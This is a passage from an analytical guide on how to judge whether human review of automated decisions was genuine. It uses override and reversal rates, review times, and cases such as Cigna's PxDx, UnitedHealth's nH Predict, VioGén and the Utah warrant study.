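The directive also changes what the evidence has to show. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can demand written reasons for such a decision and ask the platform to review it. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, give them the training and authority to override those systems, and protect them from punishment for doing so. A driver in the Uber claimants' position could therefore ask a court for the protocol, the reviewers' training records and the history of overrides, and link each to a specific duty.

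Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and a worker should check whether their state has done so before relying on it. If the state is late, the worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. A national court must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, so a judge might read an existing disclosure rule generously.

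### What to ask for first

Anyone seeking evidence should first tell the organisation in writing to preserve its logs and messages, because many systems delete them on a schedule. The requests below start with those that yield the most evidence for the least effort. An individual can obtain most of the material in the first two with an access request, while the rest usually need a regulator, a court or, for a public body, a freedom of information request.

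1. **The complete audit log for the disputed case.** It should cover the time of the machine's recommendation, every occasion on which someone opened the file or a document in it, and the time when the decision took effect. This is one short record, and the organisation can hardly call it burdensome.
2. **The recommendation, the reviewer's notes and the screen as the reviewer saw it.** If the system no longer shows the old screen, ask for a reconstruction using the version in use on that date.
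3. **The reviewer's role, training and system permissions.** Ask whether this person could have changed the result alone, and for the instructions on how to do it. If the organisation won't give a name, a job title and a staff number will do for now.
4. **Instructions and targets for reviewers, including those from before the software arrived.** Ask for every version with its date, and for the emails or slides that introduced each change.
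5. **A table of all comparable cases over a fixed period.** Each row should give the recommendation, the final decision, a code for the reviewer, and the opening and closing times. A single export without customers' names is cheaper to produce than thousands of files, and the other side can check any calculation made from it.
6. **The rules for reviewers' performance ratings, pay and discipline, then the records of the reviewers themselves.** The rules are easier to get. Limit the personal records to people who did this job, as the judge did in *Lokken*.
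7. **Documents on why the organisation bought or built the software.** Projected savings and staffing plans are the ones to name, since a plan to halve the number of reviewers is hard to reconcile with a promise that they would read every file.
8. **Interviews with a random sample of reviewers, including some who have left.** They take a lot of time, and the questions are much better once the investigator has the logs.
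9. **Source code.** It is expensive to analyse, organisations fight hardest over it, and a dispute about whether a person reviewed the case can usually do without it.

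## What override and reversal rates show

The override rate is the share of automated recommendations that reviewers changed before the decision took effect. Anyone with a record of both the recommendations and the final decisions can calculate it. A low rate is consistent with both rubber-stamping and genuine review of a good model. If bank employees change only six of every 1,000 recommendations from a scoring model, a refused loan applicant will say that nobody was really checking, while the bank will say that the model is good and its staff rightly agree with it.

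### Why one rate has several explanations

The override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong, and on what reviewers do with its wrong and right recommendations:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of those that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers change. The first term gives the rate of justified overrides and the second gives the rate of mistaken ones.

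Suppose the bank's override rate is 0.6% and every override was correct, so f is zero. Reviewers then catch a respectable 75% of the errors if 0.8% of the model's recommendations are wrong, but only 6% if 10% are wrong. Mistaken overrides add further possibilities, as these four imaginary banks show.

| | Wrong recommendations (e) | Wrong ones caught (d) | Right ones wrongly changed (f) | Override rate | Decisions still wrong after review |
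|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.8% | 75% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Bank B | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Bank C | 2% | 5% | 0.51% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Bank D | 0% | none to catch | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Banks C and D would make fewer mistakes if they sent their reviewers home.

A claimant who can estimate e independently can use the override rate to calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. If a fresh check of a sample shows that 10% of recommendations were wrong, reviewers who changed 0.6% of all recommendations caught at most 6% of the errors, and at least 9.4% of all final decisions were still wrong. Both limits hold for any value of f, because each mistaken override leaves one fewer that could have corrected an error. The usual way to estimate e is blind re-review, in which people decide past cases again without seeing the machine's recommendation.

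The parties also have to agree on what "wrong" means. That is easy if the software applied the wrong income limit to a benefit claim. It is much harder with a risk forecast, because a person given a 10% chance of reoffending may reoffend even if the forecast was correct. In such cases it is fairer to ask whether the recommendation was reasonable given the information available at the time.

Even a good estimate of d describes only a group of cases. A single override is decent evidence that somebody used discretion in that case, but if the reviewer agreed with the machine in the applicant's case, the estimate doesn't show whether the reviewer used discretion or simply accepted the output.

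### What researchers and governments have measured

One of the lowest published override rates comes from the Polish employment offices whose staff feared punishment for going against the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the profiling tool that these offices used from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could get. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the same two sociologists, cites labour ministry statistics showing that counsellors changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

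Those two figures are largely consistent, because at that rate a counsellor who had profiled 200 people would have changed about one profile. The 49.3% shows that counsellors could change profiles in practice and that many knew how. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute some of the staff's reluctance to the written justification that each change required, which took time and could be inspected by the ministry. A requirement like that lowers the share of errors that staff correct, however many they notice.

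The Polish rate also leaves out a good deal of human judgment. The tool took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and counsellors had to fit people's replies to the other 16 into preset options. The options for why someone had difficulty finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Choices like this shaped the result before there was any recommendation to override. An organisation could fairly cite them as human influence, but they do not show that anyone reviewed the tool's output.

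In Spain, police use VioGén, a program that scores a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, also gives 95%, as did officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Police practice may have stayed the same for ten years, or the later sources may have repeated an old figure, and a count for each year would show which. The rate may also be out of date, since the government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

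The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. This does not establish that officers should have overridden the program more often. If most women who report violence receive a low score, many of the killings will involve low scores even if the program ranks women correctly by risk. About 14% of the women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible later reported further harm, so neither rating meant that a woman was safe. It would be more useful to know how often officers left the score unchanged despite having information that pointed to a higher risk, which the 98 files could show.

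The published evidence on RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is vaguer. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals' evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, which is too imprecise for the formula. The agreement is also hard to interpret, because staff who see a score first may shift their own evaluations towards it.

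Evidence on the tool's accuracy is mixed. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent* cites an official study with a sample of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010. Of those the tool had rated as medium or high risk, 42.7% did not reoffend. A prisoner correctly rated as medium risk may well not reoffend, so these cases can't all be counted as errors or taken to show that staff trusted the tool far too much. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If that is right, staff who overrode it more often might well have kept more people in prison without predicting any better.

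The override rate is much higher in European air-passenger screening. Software compares airline booking data with police databases and risk criteria, and an EU directive requires staff to check every match by hand. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, that reviewers had found at least five out of six matches incorrect in 2018 and 2019.

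The figure of five out of six, or 83%, is slightly too high for 2019. According to the underlying statistics, which the European Commission (2020) collected, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers that year and staff passed 0.11% of passengers on to the authorities, so staff rejected about 81% of the people flagged. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%, which gives 84%. The difference does not affect the Court's reasoning, but "about five out of six" would be safer to quote.

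A rejection rate this high makes it difficult to call the human check a token gesture, but the rejections need not reflect much judgment. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 78,179 automatic matches in Germany in 2020 and explains that false ones often come from similar names or a missing date of birth. A clerk can dismiss many of those by comparing two records. The rate also doesn't show how many genuine suspects staff cleared by mistake or how many the software failed to flag. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the system's suitability essentially depends on this human check working properly, so a low override rate would have been more worrying here than a high one.

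### Reversals, and the decisions nobody challenges

The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that are changed on complaint or appeal. It is often easier to obtain than the override rate, because appeals leave public records. But people decide for themselves whether to appeal, so the appealed cases may differ from the rest.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over its care-prediction program, nH Predict, shows how badly a reversal rate can mislead. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that over 90% of the denials were reversed on appeal, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that the program therefore has a "90% error rate". If the reversal and appeal figures were right, then of every 100,000 denials, patients would have appealed about 200 and won about 180. Those reversals would directly show that about 0.18% of all denials were wrong.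 Nobody would know how many of the roughly 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong.

Both inputs are also questionable. The plaintiffs plead the 90% "upon information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for allegations they cannot yet prove. They take the 0.2% from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance, so multiplying the two figures combines two groups of patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and adds that the reversal figure appears to describe the whole market for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare.

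Better data are now available, and they are worse for the insurers than the 0.18%. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covers 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

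| Per 10,000 denials | Using the complaint's figures | Using the inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,710 |
| Upheld | 2 | 90 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |

If the appeals were decided correctly, between 17.1% and 99.1% of the denials were wrong. That range is still very wide, but its lower end is 95 times the lower end in the complaint. The reversal rate for denials by naviHealth, which runs nH Predict, was 97%.

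The inspector general's figures concern admission to a facility, while much of the lawsuit is about when UnitedHealth stopped paying for patients who were already there. The figures do not measure nH Predict itself, and presenting them in court as the program's error rate would be a mistake.

How often the unappealed denials were wrong depends on why people did not appeal. Patients may have skipped appeals they had no chance of winning, in which case the unappealed denials were wrong less often than the appealed ones. The plaintiffs argue that many patients were too ill, or knew too little about the process, to appeal. If so, the unappealed denials could have been wrong nearly as often. The only way to find out is to review a sample of the unappealed files.

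An insurer can offer several other explanations for a high reversal rate. A report by the health policy research organisation KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to consider the case more carefully on appeal. When few people appeal, approving their claims also costs the insurer little. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them. That rate could result from correcting denials that were almost all wrong, or from approving nearly every appeal regardless of merit.

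These explanations probably do not account for the whole pattern. The other insurers must have reversed about 92% of their appealed denials for the overall rate to reach 95%, so UnitedHealth's habits were not the only cause. The rate also varied with the type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, and Healthcare Dive reports 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. Automatic outside review applies to all three kinds of care, so it cannot by itself explain why the rate was so much higher for nursing facilities. The first decisions on nursing facilities differed in some way, perhaps in the paperwork or the reviewing.

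Broader figures also need care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients appealed 11.5% of denials for all kinds of care and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. KFF reports a reversal rate of 67% for 2025, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the later one covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Among those six, the rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene.

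Reversals do not prove that people were not reviewing the denials, although the complaint against UnitedHealth treats them as proof. A doctor can study an incomplete file for half an hour, refuse the request, and see a colleague reverse the decision once the missing scan arrives. Equally, a denial can be correct even if nobody read the file. A claimant should therefore ask for the reversals in which the appeal file contained nothing new. If a second doctor repeatedly reached the opposite result from the same documents, the first review starts to look careless or absent.

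A low reversal rate isn't strong evidence of genuine review either. If the people who hear appeals see the same score and trust it as much as the first reviewers did, they will confirm its mistakes.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose ten bank employees each review 1,000 recommendations and together change 3% of them. Each employee may have changed about 30, or one may have changed 300 and the other nine none. In the second case, nine employees approved the recommendations without really reviewing them. The applicant therefore needs to know which employee handled her file and how often that employee changed recommendations.

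In a small sample, a conscientious reviewer can appear not to be reviewing cases at all. Someone who overrides 1% of recommendations on average has a 37% chance of overriding none in a batch of 100, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of overriding none in 1,000. Differences between reviewers are most informative if the bank assigned the files at random, because otherwise a reviewer with many overrides may have been given harder applications.

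The direction of the overrides also matters. Suppose a bank's system recommends 500 approvals and 500 refusals, and employees turn 30 of the approvals into refusals but change none of the refusals. The bank can truthfully report an override rate of 3%, but the rate for people in the applicant's position is zero. The bank's evidence would show that its staff could override the system but did so only to customers' disadvantage.

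Some systems allow changes in only one direction. AlgorithmWatch reports that Spanish officers can raise a VioGén score by hand. Where reviewers can only raise a score, they can't correct one that is too high, however carefully they look. This limit may be a sensible precaution in domestic violence cases, where a missed danger can be fatal. An insurer that let reviewers shorten a patient's care but not extend it would find the limit harder to defend.

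An average can also hide large differences in how an organisation treats different groups. The HHS OIG found that insurers denied 12% of nursing-facility requests overall, but 40% of those for people who already lived in a nursing home. Override rates should also be broken down by group, particularly for the claimant's group.

An override rate can change depending on which cases are counted, even if the reviewing stays the same. KFF notes that when insurers exempt trusted doctors from asking for approval, the remaining requests are more doubtful, so the approval rate drops. Similarly, if a bank lets software approve the easy applications and sends only borderline ones to staff, its override rate will probably rise. The rate will fall if the bank counts the easy ones too. KFF also notes that insurers can publish percentages without counts, so a reader cannot tell whether a reversal rate of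 0% means that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. Anyone asking for an override rate should therefore also ask for the number of overrides and the number of decisions counted.

A change over time is often the best evidence in the table. The immigration detainees in New York used one when they showed that releases collapsed after June 2017. But a falling override rate, unlike a falling release rate, could simply mean that the software has improved. Suppose 10% of a tool's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. If they make no mistaken changes, the override rate is 6%. If an update cuts the errors to 2% and reviewers still catch 60% of them, the rate falls to 1.2%. The rate would also fall to 1.2% if the tool stayed the same but a manager's email frightened staff into correcting only 12% of its errors.

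The dates usually help to show whether the email or better software lowered the override rate. If the rate dropped in the week of the email and the next software update came four months later, the bank needs to explain the drop. Reversals on appeal may also rise after such an email, whereas an improvement in the software should reduce the number of people with good grounds to complain.

### When more overrides make decisions worse

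Research on American bail judges suggests that overrides often make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), compared judges' overrides of a risk algorithm with what would have happened had they followed it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

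Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of those but also change 10% of the right ones. Their override rate of 12.5% looks healthy, but they leave 11.5% of decisions wrong, more than twice the machine's own error rate. If all mistakes are equally serious and there are only two possible outcomes, overriding improves decisions only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

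Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This comes closer to measuring d than any overall override rate does, because the researchers could work out the correct scores.

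Results from newer studies are mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a judge saw a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made those decisions worse. In a randomised trial, Grimon and Mills found that giving child protection workers a risk score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers did not simply follow the score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person alone outperformed the AI.

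An override policy therefore has to fit the tool and the people who check it. Reviewers have a good reason to disagree with the software when they have information it lacks, such as something learned in a phone call with the family, but those who look at the same data and go with their instinct mostly add random error.

A court can't determine from any of this whether a review was genuine. Even a judge who overrides an algorithm at random influences the result. Nor can an organisation excuse a reviewer's absence by proving that its software is more accurate than people, though that accuracy may be a good argument for changing the law.

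### Should the law set a minimum?

Neither the SCHUFA judgment nor the European guidelines set a minimum override rate. With a legal minimum, a regulator could check compliance quickly, organisations would know in advance what they had to meet, and the loan applicant would not need to prove what an employee was thinking.

Any fixed minimum override rate would reward the wrong organisations. If the minimum were 2%, a bank whose model is wrong in 0.8% of cases would have to wrongly change at least 1.2% of all decisions to reach it, even if its staff caught every error. It would then make more mistakes than the model alone. A bank whose model is wrong in 10% of cases could meet the minimum and still get at least 8% of its decisions wrong. As software improves, banks with accurate models should become more common.

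A minimum override rate would also be easy to manipulate. Managers could tell staff to change one recommendation in 50, or to adjust credit limits by €10 and record each adjustment as an override. They could also send staff only cases where the model was unsure. Reviewers short of their quota would find something to change, and the affected customers would have a more serious complaint than before.

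A maximum override rate makes no more sense. Passenger screening would fail a rule that treated frequent overrides as proof of a defective system, even though it was doing what the directive requires.

The override rate is better used to decide when the burden of substantiation applies. If bank staff changed none of 1,000 recommended refusals, the bank should have to include in its account independent evidence of how often the model was wrong. If a fair sample put the error rate at one in 1,000, the lack of overrides would be unremarkable, because there was a 37% chance that the batch contained no errors. If the sample put it at one in 20, about 50 people were wrongly refused and the reviewers corrected none of those refusals. The bank would then need very good evidence that anyone had read the files.

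## What review time and caseload show

Review time is part of the evidence because it can show that a reviewer could not have read the file. The time available per case is the reviewers' paid hours divided by the number of cases they decide. The time spent on a case comes from system timestamps, usually as the interval between when a reviewer opened the case and when she decided it.

Short review times are better evidence that a review was not genuine than long ones are that it was. A reliable record of five seconds shows that nobody read a ten-page file. A record of ten minutes does not establish that anyone did, because the employee may have left the file open while doing something else.

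### Time available and time spent

The bank employee who closed 300 files in an eight-hour day had 96 seconds for each, or 72 if breaks and meetings took two hours. The loan applicant can calculate this from staffing and case numbers, without seeing a log.

The average does not show how the employee divided her day. She might have spent ten minutes on the applicant's file and hurried through the others. But the average limits how many files she could have reviewed properly. If a proper review takes at least six minutes, she could have completed at most 80 in eight hours, or 27% of the 300. The largest share of cases that can be reviewed properly is the time available per case divided by the shortest time a proper review takes.

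Timestamps might show that the employee had the applicant's own file open for 20 seconds. That is stronger evidence than the 96-second average because, like the four seconds in *Bock*, it concerns the disputed decision. Review can take much less than the available time if staff have other duties, wait for cases to arrive, or finish early.

The AEPD's example of 100 reports of 100 pages a day also concerns the time available. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have 4.8 minutes for each report and would have to read about 21 pages a minute. The AEPD adds that the reviewer may have other tasks. If those tasks take two hours, the rate rises to about 28 pages a minute.

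*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) gives 238 words a minute as the average adult reading speed for non-fiction. At that speed, a 100-page report with 250 words a page takes about 105 minutes to read, so the reviewer could finish four a day. The organisation's best answer is that nobody needs to read all 100 pages. In 4.8 minutes a person can read four or five, which might be enough if the decision depends on a short summary and the rest is annexes. The organisation would then have to explain how a reviewer who reads only the summary could notice that it was wrong.

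### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for review time concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor.

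Cigna used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on its list of accepted illnesses for a test or treatment. If it wasn't, a medical director signed the rejection. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

The caseloads alone would have raised suspicion. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working eight hours a day for 40 days, the doctor would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim, even with no other duties. At Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, rejecting all 121,000 would have taken about 40 hours.

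The former doctor's account of ten seconds for 50 claims works out to 0.2 seconds each, which is less than the 1.2-second average. Some doctors may have been slower, or the average may include pauses between batches. Even at 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 would take a minute, which is long enough to glance down a list but not to open 50 files.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding.

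If PxDx only checks whether two codes match, a doctor may have little to add, and a very quick check might cause few mistakes. That may justify relying on the software, but it doesn't show that a doctor reviewed the claim. It also fits poorly with Cigna telling patients that their care had not been medically necessary. The likely effect of adding a nerve test to the list, which Cigna considered in 2014, also goes beyond correcting clerical errors. Cigna had been paying for the test without review, and it estimated that the change would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

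A longer review would not necessarily have produced a better decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and refused again because they showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer then decided in his favour.

#### What the court decided

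Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). A US House committee also asked the company for documents, ProPublica later reported. Cigna told the court that the original article was "misleading and inflammatory" and that the lawsuits misunderstood PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

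In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case against Cigna continue. According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd rejected the reading that an algorithm can make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", holding that it conflicts with the plain language of the plan.

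California law separately allows only a physician or another competent health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. Drozd wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request "allegedly" cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, he had to assume that the complaint was true. The ruling therefore supports the argument that 1.2 seconds is legally too short, but the plaintiffs still had to prove that Cigna's doctors spent so little time.

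An average review time helps only a claimant who can show that her own case went through the system. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not use the figure. A Cigna medical officer swore that patients receive a separate letter whenever PxDx leads to a denial, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The three plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd dismissed their claims about PxDx.

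Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he gave them permission to try again. The parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) shows that in May of that year, three plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties in running their plans, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied even that PxDx is an "algorithm". Law360's case page, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al*, links the lawsuit to a January 2026 article on the health care AI disputes to watch that year.

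### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

An applicant has no access to an organisation's logs, but she usually knows when she applied and when the answer came. Derek Mobley used such times in his lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen job applications. Mobley says the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., and other rejections also came outside business hours.

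In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin (2024) considered the timing of the rejections along with their number and the allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. Together, these supported a "plausible inference" that the software was automatically rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. That was enough for this part of the case to continue.

Fifty-five minutes is plenty of time for a person to read a job application, so the inference depends on the hour. A recruiter on a night shift or in another time zone could have made the decision. If the two times came from clocks in different zones, the length of the gap could also be wrong. However, a system that holds emails and sends them overnight would not explain this rejection, because any human decision must have come within the 55 minutes.

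Even proof that software sent the rejection would not show why it did so. The employer might, for example, have set it to reject anyone without a particular licence. That would still be an automated decision, but it would not support Mobley's claim that Workday's own screening tools are biased.

A larger set of times would be more informative. Nine to five on weekdays makes up 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 24%. If office staff made the decisions and the emails went out at once, nearly all the rejections should fall within those hours. If most fall outside them, and each follows its application by about the same interval, software is a much more likely explanation. An applicant whose loan is refused eight seconds after applying doesn't need this analysis.

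Two years after the 2024 ruling, the parties were still arguing over which claims could go ahead. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a March 2026 order had changed little. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report that in June Lin granted in part and denied in part another motion to dismiss.

### How closely Utah's judges read

Researchers can estimate how closely people read from a large set of log times. US police often need a warrant from a judge before they search a home or take a suspect's blood. De Figueiredo and colleagues analysed over 33,000 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The judges were in a similar position to the bank's employee, although no software recommended an outcome. They saw only one side's case and approved over 93% of applications the first time.

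Utah's system recorded when an officer submitted a warrant application, when the judge first opened it, when the judge decided, and when the officer served the warrant. Few systems record the first opening, but the researchers needed it to separate the time an application spent in the queue from the time a judge spent on it.

The median review lasted three minutes and three seconds, and 11% took a minute or less. To test whether judges had time to read the officer's sworn statement, the researchers compared each approval time with the statement's word count and with the time a judge would need at speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. A substantial share of the approvals were too quick even for someone reading at 650 words a minute, nearly three times the average adult speed.

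Judges and lawyers who saw the early results offered innocent explanations, and the researchers tested several:

- **Routine cases.** Drink-driving applications are short and very alike, and judges approved them in a median of 1:58. Leaving them out raised the median approval time only from 2:50 to 3:11.
- **Standard wording.** The researchers used a language model to isolate the facts in each statement, which cut the median length from 979 words to 465. Many approvals were still too quick for the judge to have read even the facts.
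- **Near-identical applications.** Leaving these out slightly lowered the median time, when the explanation predicted that it would rise.

This is good evidence about the quickest approvals but not about the typical one. At 238 words a minute, a judge could read the 465 words of facts in a typical application in just under two minutes. A review of 2 minutes 50 seconds would therefore leave nearly a minute to think.

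The researchers also found almost no correlation between the length of a statement and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This probably makes the judges look worse than they were. Extreme values can distort this kind of correlation, and the data still included an approval that apparently took 43 hours. When the researchers controlled for other factors, length had a statistically significant effect on the time spent. Their medians for different types of crime also suggest that judges spent longer on longer applications.

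| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Length divided by time (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

These speeds are high but possible for someone who knows the forms well. The typical judge may have read or skimmed most of the application, but many of the quickest approvals can't have involved a full reading.

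Denials took much longer than approvals, with a median of 6:54. In principle a denial could be quicker, because a judge can stop at the first missing requirement. The researchers think judges start out expecting to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. The same comparison is useful for people who review software's decisions. If bank employees spend ten seconds when they agree with the model and six minutes when they override it, they may read only the files where they notice something unusual. Part of the difference may also be the time it takes to write down a reason.

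Courts will want to know how long the reviewed document was. In 2018 a defendant told a Utah appeals court that a judge had approved a warrant less than five minutes after the police applied for it. The court was not persuaded, because the application was only two pages long.

### Errors in time data

Batch approval can make recorded review times too long or too short. If an employee opens a list of 50 recommended refusals, looks at it for a minute and approves them all, the system may record a minute for every case, 1.2 seconds for every case, or a minute for the first and nothing for the other 49. Dozens of decisions with the same closing time suggest a batch. A claimant should then ask whether the employee could open the individual files from the list, and whether she did.

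Reviews look longer than they were when reviewers leave windows open. The longest review in the Utah data lasted 126 days, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that judges forgot some applications. One way to detect this is to add up an employee's recorded review times for a day. If they total 14 hours in an eight-hour shift, she had several files open at once or left some unattended.

A few forgotten files can greatly inflate an average review time. The mean in Utah was 22 minutes 45 seconds, but it fell to 9 minutes 3 seconds when the researchers removed just 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours. Utah Public Radio reported an average of about eight minutes in an earlier set of nearly 9,400 approvals, although almost 60% of them took less than three minutes. An organisation can therefore truthfully report an average of eight minutes per case even when most cases get far less.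 The median is a better guide, and the number of cases reviewed in less than a given time is better still.

Logged time can understate a review when some of the work happens outside the system. An employee might study a printed file, phone the customer, discuss the case with a colleague and then take 15 seconds to enter her decision. Similarly, a log of the fourth Uber driver's file might not have shown the interview with him. An organisation that relies on such work should be able to produce some trace of it for the case in dispute, such as a call record or a calendar entry.

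Software faults can also shorten the recorded review time. Some Utah judges said the system had kicked them out mid-review. The researchers found no sign that this had restarted the timer, but they acknowledged that their data probably would not have shown it.

A short review time can also be accurately recorded and have an innocent explanation. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found that a judge had viewed a five-page statement for 34 seconds before letting police put a GPS tracker on a suspected drug dealer's car. Court officials explained that a judge who has already read and refused an application needs little time to check the corrected version, and that several applications from one large investigation may contain the same facts. A claimant should therefore find out whether the reviewer had already seen the case, or a nearly identical one, before calling the review empty.

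If an organisation says its reviews were quick because the cases were easy, the harder cases should have taken longer. The claimant can check this by grouping the cases by length or type and comparing review times. The explanation fails if employees spend 20 seconds on a one-page file and the same time on a 30-page file.

### How to set a minimum time

A claimant who argues that a review was too short needs to know how long a proper one takes. de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true baseline for this. Reading speed gives a lower limit for reading the text, but a reviewer also has to compare documents and reach a view. The most defensible way to set a minimum is to time competent people doing the task.

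The testers should have the same qualifications as the real reviewers and some practice with the system. They should work on a random sample of past cases, perhaps 40, using the same screen and documents the reviewers had. For each case they should do what the law or contract requires, which for the bank means checking the data, considering anything the model left out, and writing a sentence on why they agree or disagree with the recommendation. Someone times the work and discards any case in which the tester missed an important fact.

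The minimum review time for each type of case should be the time taken by the fastest sound review. An average would be unfair because many careful reviewers are faster than average. Suppose the fastest tester needs 70 seconds to review a simple loan file, but the bank's employees closed 62% of such files in under 30 seconds. The bank would find it hard to attribute that difference to skill.

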